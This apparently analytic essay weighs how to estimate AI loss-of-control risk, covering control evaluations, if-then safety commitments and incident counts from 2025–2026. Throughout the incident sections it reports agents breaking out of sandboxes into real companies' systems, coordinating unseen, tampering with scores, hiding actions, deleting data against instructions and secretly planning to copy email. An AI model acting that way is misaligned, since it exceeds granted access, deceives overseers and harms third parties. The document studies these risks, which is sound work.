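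Control evaluations also support an inability argument, but one about the model and its safeguards together. They set the chance of an attempt at 100%, so they can answer the second question in the table without an answer to the first. If safeguards would fail against a determined model only 0.1% of the time, the chance of catastrophe by that route is at most 0.1%, whatever the model's aims. Control evaluations are therefore the best replacement for the original reply.

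Control evaluations are also harder to do well. A control evaluation covers a model only while it runs behind the tested safeguards, so it can't support a claim about stolen weights or a customer who switches the monitoring off. The red team must also be at least as good as the model at finding strategies. Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests.

The safeguards must also be working. Mowshowitz questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because the company did not notice unintended internet access across 141,006 test runs until it reviewed its records. A control evaluation that assumed a sealed environment would not have applied to those runs.

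### Power and access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. They argue that even a capable system can do great harm only if it also has power and access, both of which people can withhold. They expect organisations to give AI systems control over important decisions slowly, after the systems have proved reliable in less critical work. They also recommend established controls, such as audits, monitoring, and limiting each system to the access it needs.

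This is a better reason to expect a low P(harm | able) than the record of mistaken fears, because it describes something that would prevent the harm and that outsiders can check. Some of what AI companies did in 2026 supports it. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and offers Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work met them. It also planned to give only a small approved group the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

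Others argue that companies will give capable agents power and access because that is what makes them useful. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, Anthropic said Claude models wrote 90% of its code. In a description of GPT-6.2 Astra's risks that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also assumes extensive access. It warns that research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights. They could also alter experimental results that people rely on for later decisions, and such changes might look like ordinary work.

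Hospitals and power companies may well adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. AI developers, which hold the weights of the most capable models and train their successors, are adopting it much faster. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy does little to block a route to loss of control that starts inside one of these companies.

The distinction between capability and power is also less clear for a model that can exploit unknown flaws in well-protected networks, because it may be able to gain access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders have the same tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic to fix flaws that successive Claude models found, and its engineer Brian Grinstead told reporters that each round left fewer and subtler flaws. But he added that Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, so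 the earlier rounds had not found everything.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks policymakers should ask what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and limits that its operators enforce imperfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that operators should enforce the limits better. Both sides can agree on that, and the dispute is over whether operators will do it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone doesn't cause a catastrophe, but their optimism depends on companies being careful under commercial pressure, which testing a model can't measure. A company can also give an agent new access in an afternoon, long before anyone revises the estimate of risk.

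### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a way to act on such risks without first agreeing on their probability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place". For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help. A developer without the safeguards would have to delay releasing the model or, in some cases, stop developing it.

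Such commitments turn the capability-conditional reply into policy, and people can accept them without estimating the chance of catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks models are nowhere near the threshold can accept one because she doesn't expect it to take effect, and a worried researcher can accept it because it will apply if he is right.

OpenAI's safety rules follow this pattern. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, such as cybersecurity, must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. Several abilities closer to loss of control, including autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, were in a separate group that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The framework also does not specify how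 small the risk must be. Giving a number would require an estimate of P(harm | able).

A commitment has a low expected cost while its condition seems unlikely to be met. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic in 2024 saw a 2% chance that a company's models would reach a threshold within three years, and that the promised safeguards would then cost $20 billion. Her expected cost was $400 million. If a model reaches the threshold in 2026, the cost is the full $20 billion. She can then say that she accepted the promise because she didn't expect to have to keep it, and that she never agreed that a model with this ability would probably cause a catastrophe. She will ask how often such models cause catastrophes, but nobody has a base rate to give her.

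The worried researcher can answer that the company made its promise in advance to avoid having this argument under commercial pressure. A person who buys fire insurance can't ask for the premium back because the house didn't burn down. This is a good reason for a company to keep its promise, but it doesn't show that the promise was wise, and it is a weak argument against a government that never made one.

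People can also reopen the argument by disputing whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's rules include a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's AI research and development. In its November system card, Anthropic said that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double that pace. Mowshowitz objects that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave two or more. The estimate came from a more advanced internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close. An estimate this uncertain can't show that the speedup is below two. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

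Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that a company may relax a rule if it has good evidence, since nobody would write a strict rule they could never change. But he thinks the bar for relaxing one should be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open what counts as good evidence when there are no past catastrophes to learn from.

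Companies have also weakened the "then" part of their commitments. The critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, and may do little to reduce the danger if its competitors carry on.

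Some companies have nevertheless accepted costly delays. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it.

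Whether such a delay is worth its cost depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the commitment was meant to avoid having to estimate. If a six-week delay costs $6 billion and reduces the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, it pays for itself when that chance is above 0.3%. The worried person in the earlier table, who puts the chance at 5%, would therefore support the delay, and the confident person, who puts it at 0.005%, would oppose it, though both agree that the model can take every step.

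## Do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 supply the missing base rate?

Nobody has a record of how often capable AI systems cause catastrophes, but there are now many smaller failures to count. In 2025 and 2026 users and companies reported AI systems that ignored instructions, deleted data and broke into other organisations' computers. These reports can look like the accident records missing from the insurer's table.

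### 698 incidents on X

The best-known count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases that users had posted on X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They wanted evidence from ordinary use because experiments on scheming are often artificial, and because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. They worked in four stages:

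1. A keyword search found posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included a picture or a link to a shared conversation. There were 3,391,950 of them.
2. A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant, such as advertising, and kept doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence for which an ordinary error was the less plausible explanation. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
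4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Most of these incidents were minor or only partly documented. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included no request for anything like this.

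Other agents did things that researchers had previously seen mostly in experiments. One deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop. Another pretended to be a different company's model for seven hours. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or faking good behaviour during training, but such cases would hardly show up in ordinary use.

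The researchers checked the model's scores against those of two human experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is encouraging, although the researchers had picked the best of nine models on those same 52 posts, and a consensus is easier to match than one person's opinion.

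A bigger worry is how rare the incidents are among the posts. If the model wrongly gave a high score to one irrelevant post in 500, that would add about 365 false reports to the 895. A check on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. The serious cases are more trustworthy than the total, because the researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and concentrated their own reading on the highest scores.

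### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a rate

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%. This measures how good the researchers' search was, not how often AI misbehaves, because they found the 183,420 posts by searching for misbehaviour. In the same way, an insurer who searched social media for pictures of damaged cars could not learn how often people crash by dividing the number of real accidents by the number of pictures.

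The result also depends on which stage of the search she uses. Dividing the same 698 incidents by all 3,391,950 posts gives 0.02%, about an eighteenth of the earlier figure. A broader list of keywords would lower it again, even if AI systems behaved no better.

To calculate a rate, we need to know how many times a model could have misbehaved, including the times it didn't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't supply this number. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't notice misbehaviour, don't use X, or work for companies that forbid them to share screenshots. The rate per task could still be tiny, since people use these systems an enormous number of times a day.

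### Is misbehaviour becoming more common?

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold, and posts expressing any negative reaction to AI increased 1.3-fold. The rise in incidents is too large to be chance, and people talking more about AI explains only part of it.

The number of reported incidents equals the number of tasks times the rate of misbehaviour per task times the share of cases that somebody posts with good evidence. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, which can manage a user's email and files. If agents did two and a half times as much work by the end, and users had become twice as likely to post a clear screenshot, the count would rise fivefold with no change in the rate of misbehaviour per task. Shaffer Shane and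 colleagues accept that their data can't separate these explanations.

The Centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. 0dev's summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up 94% on the previous month, which implies about 158 in June. Hindustan Times quotes the Centre's figure of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

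The new peak was only about 8% above the one in March, although news reports emphasised the near doubling since June. July as a whole averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. So the count fell by about half in the spring and then recovered. Companies kept releasing more capable models throughout, so capability can't be the only cause. Publicity may have contributed to the summer rise, because news of a break-in by OpenAI's agents came out in mid-July.

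Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the 2026 total at more than 1,600 by late August, mostly from software developers describing their own work. In one of the less technical cases, an Australian's OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. The agent apologised but couldn't restore the stranger's place.

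Most of the incidents did no great harm, but Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the share in the more serious categories has risen, particularly for deception. That share is more informative than the total, which can rise merely because people use more agents. But the share could also rise if users became bored with small incidents and stopped posting them.

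Other organisations arrive at such different totals that a politician can find a figure to support almost any claim about how many incidents there have been. The AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of harm from AI and relies heavily on news reports, added 148 entries from May to July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Bouke's stricter count came to 22 reports in 21 months. The OECD's incident monitor groups all of the Observatory's July cases into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

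### Break-ins during tests

The incidents that worried governments most happened while companies were testing their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents did cybersecurity tasks. Hundreds of agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes. The Indian Express, describing a review by METR and Redwood Research, reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. They found a way to communicate, divided up the work and reached the internet. Some tried to interfere with their scores or hide what they were doing.

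Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for help with the test. Arab 48 says about 700 agents had cooperated. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, largely with its own AI-based defences, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that no human had noticed the agents working together.

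Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes these cases and a third set from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. The table also includes one more case from OpenAI and two cases involving Google and Amazon products from the study of posts on X.

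| System | What contributed | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Impossible tasks, a weak sandbox and no live monitoring | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accidental internet access; a real business had a name like the fictional target's | Downloaded user data and deleted records | Anthropic found it in a later review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Accidental internet access | Malicious software ran on 15 strangers' systems | The software was online for about an hour |
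| Anthropic research model | Accidental internet access | Broke into unrelated accounts | The model backed off |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidental internet access; the model tried to abort and failed | Read a user's personal information | Anthropic disclosed it later |
| Mythos 5 in a UK government test | Internet access allowed, misuse filters off | None found; it used fake identities to push harmful code | A human volunteer rejected the code |
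| OpenAI agent, autumn 2026 | Perhaps a side effect of safety training; OpenAI is unsure | None; it wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly | It never ran them |
| Google's Antigravity | Misread an instruction to clear a cache | Deleted a user's whole drive, including years of photographs | The loss may be permanent |
| Amazon's Kiro | Decided to delete an environment and build it again | A 13-hour outage | People knew of it only after the service had failed |

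The causes differ more than the phrase "loss of control" suggests. Google's agent seems to have misunderstood its user, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that poor understanding, rather than scheming, might explain most of the severe harms in their data. Mythos 5's case is harder to dismiss. During the test, it wrote in its reasoning that the action would be a real attack if the internet was real, and called it "not okay". It then decided the environment was staged and went ahead.

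The way these cases came to light also makes a complete count unlikely. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching old records, and OpenAI learned of suspicious activity after its agents' victim had gone public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes another group of agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis while working on a research benchmark. If companies monitor their agents better next year, known incidents could rise even as actual incidents fall.

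### Rates with a denominator

A few tests do provide proper rates, because the testers recorded every run, including the uneventful ones.

| Test | Result | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 runs reached and broke into real systems | 0.004% | Internet access supposedly off |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions | 8% | Internet access on, safeguards off |
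| UK AI Security Institute, simulated attack | GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack nobody had asked for | 6.3% | Fully simulated, misuse filters off |
| The same simulation | GPT-6 Astra did so | 29.2% | Fully simulated, misuse filters off |

The rate in the UK institute's real-internet test is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review. That ratio doesn't measure the difference in the agents' behaviour, because a model could reach a real company only if its run had a live connection. If few of Anthropic's runs had one, the rate among connected runs would be higher than the review's 0.004%, perhaps much higher. Anthropic's six runs also exclude the fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed afterwards.

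The 8% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%, because there were only 122 runs. The figure counts runs, and some runs contained more than one unsanctioned action. The Institute for Security and Technology reports 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5, while Hindustan Times later reported 19, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A rate per action or per hour would differ from the rate per run, and so would each model's own rate.

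In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks at more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. These rates combine how often a model tries to attack with how often it succeeds. If both models tried in 32% of runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nine-tenths, their rates would be about 6% and 29%, even though they were equally inclined to attack. The combined figure is still the right one to watch for someone worried about harm, because a failed attempt does less damage.

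These figures are base rates. If the UK institute repeated its July test with the same models and settings, it could expect unsanctioned actions in roughly one run in 12 and plan its precautions accordingly. But the figures don't apply to a bank or a hospital that keeps its safeguards on, or even to the institute's next test if it changes the models.

### The case for treating incidents as warnings

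Some people think the small incidents foreshadow larger ones without claiming that a formula connects them. Stuart Russell, for example, argues from the mechanism. He says that OpenAI asked its agents to do well in an exam, and that they decided to steal information that would help and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He told the Hindustan Times summit that such events have so far happened "in cyberspace" but could easily happen in financial markets. An agent that treats a company's defences as an obstacle to finishing a task might treat other limits the same way.

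Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the incidents to near misses in aviation, which airlines report so that they can find a fault before it kills anyone. They point out that the harm from a given kind of misbehaviour depends on what the agent can access. An agent that gets round a ban on deleting files wastes a programmer's afternoon, but the same behaviour could do far more damage in a power station's control system. Harm could therefore grow even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same.

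The Hugging Face case partly supports this comparison. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox was not new, and earlier models had stopped when they hit the same obstacle. Arab 48 cites reports that OpenAI employees had seen signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks before the agents got out. If so, there were near misses before the break-in that people could have acted on. It would be useful to know how many similar signs led to nothing, but companies rarely publish those.

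The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* turns the idea into a warning system borrowed from intelligence agencies. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the designers didn't intend, and gradual drift in behaviour. Analysts use documented cases of these indicators to set a warning level.

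| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

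In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology put the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK cases at Level 2. That is debatable even by its own definitions. It found three indicators in the UK case (deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources), and three in a single case is one of the signs of Level 4. The UK case therefore qualifies for Level 4 if one sign is enough, but not if an event must show every sign listed for a level, because nobody found any resulting harm.

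The scale helps officials and engineers discuss the same evidence, but it doesn't assign a probability to any level. A move from Level 2 to Level 3 would mean there had been more incidents, but no one knows how much closer that would bring Level 5. Forecasters can say how often a tropical storm becomes a hurricane because they have watched many storms, whereas nobody has watched a case go from Level 2 to Level 5.

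The incidents are stronger evidence about what can happen than about how often it will. It is now hard to defend the claim, open to a sceptic before 2026, that agents misbehave only in contrived experiments, or that a large group of them could not cooperate for long without someone noticing. A red team that lists routes to a catastrophe also has fewer steps to imagine, because some of them have happened.

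### Can we extrapolate from small events to large ones?

Someone might try to estimate how often large AI incidents happen by extrapolating from small ones, as scientists do with asteroids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,600 incidents a year each do at least $2,000 of damage. A catastrophe costing $20 trillion would be ten billion times as large, which is ten tenfold increases. Its estimated frequency depends on how much rarer incidents become with each tenfold increase in damage.

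| For each tenfold increase in damage, incidents become | Incidents a year above $20,000 | Expected catastrophes above $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 160 | One in about 6 million years |
| 5 times rarer | 320 | One in about 6,000 years |
| 3 times rarer | 533 | One in about 37 years |
| Half as common | 800 | About three every two years |

All four rows start from the same 1,600 incidents. The safety rule that is worth its cost above a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would be justified if incidents became three times rarer at each step, which gives a 2.7% chance a year, but not if they became five times rarer. Even the absurd bottom row is hard to reject on one year's record, because it gives about a one in five chance of a year without a catastrophe.

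Better data on damage could show which row fits the small incidents. If 530 of the 1,600 did more than $20,000 of damage, the third row would fit well. But we'd still have to assume that the pattern continues for nine more steps, far beyond anything observed. The pattern could easily change with AI, whereas asteroids obey the same physics at every size. More people notice large failures and try to stop them, which would make catastrophes rarer than we'd estimate from the small incidents. But a system that disabled the means of stopping it would remove the usual limit on damage.

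The curves that Freitas-Groff fitted to deaths caused by AI differed for the same reason. With 1,600 cases instead of a few dozen, he could estimate the lower end of the curve more precisely, but he still wouldn't know which curve to use at the upper end.

### The sceptical reading

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of the assumptions of *AI as Normal Technology* in a September 2026 essay, according to the Indian Express. Companies had implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected, and agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. This is a considerable concession, because their earlier optimism relied on such controls.

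But they don't accept that people are losing control of AI. The agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, humans could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. According to The Indian Express, weak containment calls for better security, and badly specified tasks call for better alignment. The case for slowing down AI development would become much stronger if systems began to defeat serious attempts to control them.

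The evidence about the summer's tests supports much of this. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is far more worried, agrees that the agents were focused on finishing their tasks and weren't pursuing any broader aim. It also found the same three conditions in every case: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. All three are mistakes a company can avoid, so incidents that depend on them are weak evidence about what would happen without them.

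But some of the most experienced organisations in the field made these choices while testing for dangerous abilities. Containment also depended partly on who the victim was. Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that a less well-defended organisation could have suffered much more. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that labs moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer, but that their ability to detect loss of control still lags behind what agents can do.

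Some critics object to how people describe these incidents. Eryk Salvaggio of the University of Cambridge argues that calling a system "rogue" or "scheming" assumes an intention that its behaviour may not establish. Petra Molnar, an anthropologist and lawyer at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous when the harm is spectacular and as a misused tool when it is mundane, and that both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company. These are good reasons to describe incidents plainly and to hold companies liable for them, but they don't settle how dangerous the behaviour is, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agent intended it.

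A sceptic can also ask whether we would have seen these incidents anyway. Suppose she gives a 1% chance that AI will one day escape control catastrophically. She thinks incidents like those of 2026 would be 95% likely if that is going to happen, and still 70% likely if it isn't, because companies are giving new and unreliable software a great deal of access. After seeing the incidents, she should raise her estimate only to about 1.4%.

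On the same numbers, a year without incidents would have reduced her 1% to about 0.17%, because such a year has a 5% chance in the dangerous world and a 30% chance in the safe one. The incidents are modest evidence that a catastrophe is coming, but a year without them would have been fairly strong evidence that one isn't.

### Which reference class is still empty?

The reference class of loss-of-control incidents is no longer empty. Well over a thousand incidents have been reported, and companies or official testers have confirmed a smaller number. There are also a few measured rates, which people can use to predict further incidents in similar conditions. AI systems have escaped their operators' limits outside laboratory exercises, so a sceptic is wrong to say that this has never happened.

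The reference class of catastrophic loss of control is still empty. None of the harms reported so far is known to have come close to $1.4 billion, the minimum at which *The Loss of Control Playbook* counts an event as loss of control. In the cases described here, people stopped the system or it stopped by itself. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Hindustan Times. His estimate is a personal judgement that could not have come from counting incidents.

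Counting every incident as a catastrophe that failed to happen would not fill the gap. Since none of the incidents became catastrophic, the 95% upper bound on the share that do would be 13% from Bouke's 22 reports and 0.18% from the Observatory's 1,664. Even the lower figure would allow three catastrophes in the next 1,664 incidents. This method also counts a lost place in a gym class as a test of whether people can regain control of a system that is determined to keep it. If we count only cases in which a capable system made a sustained attempt to stay out of human control, we have no cases.
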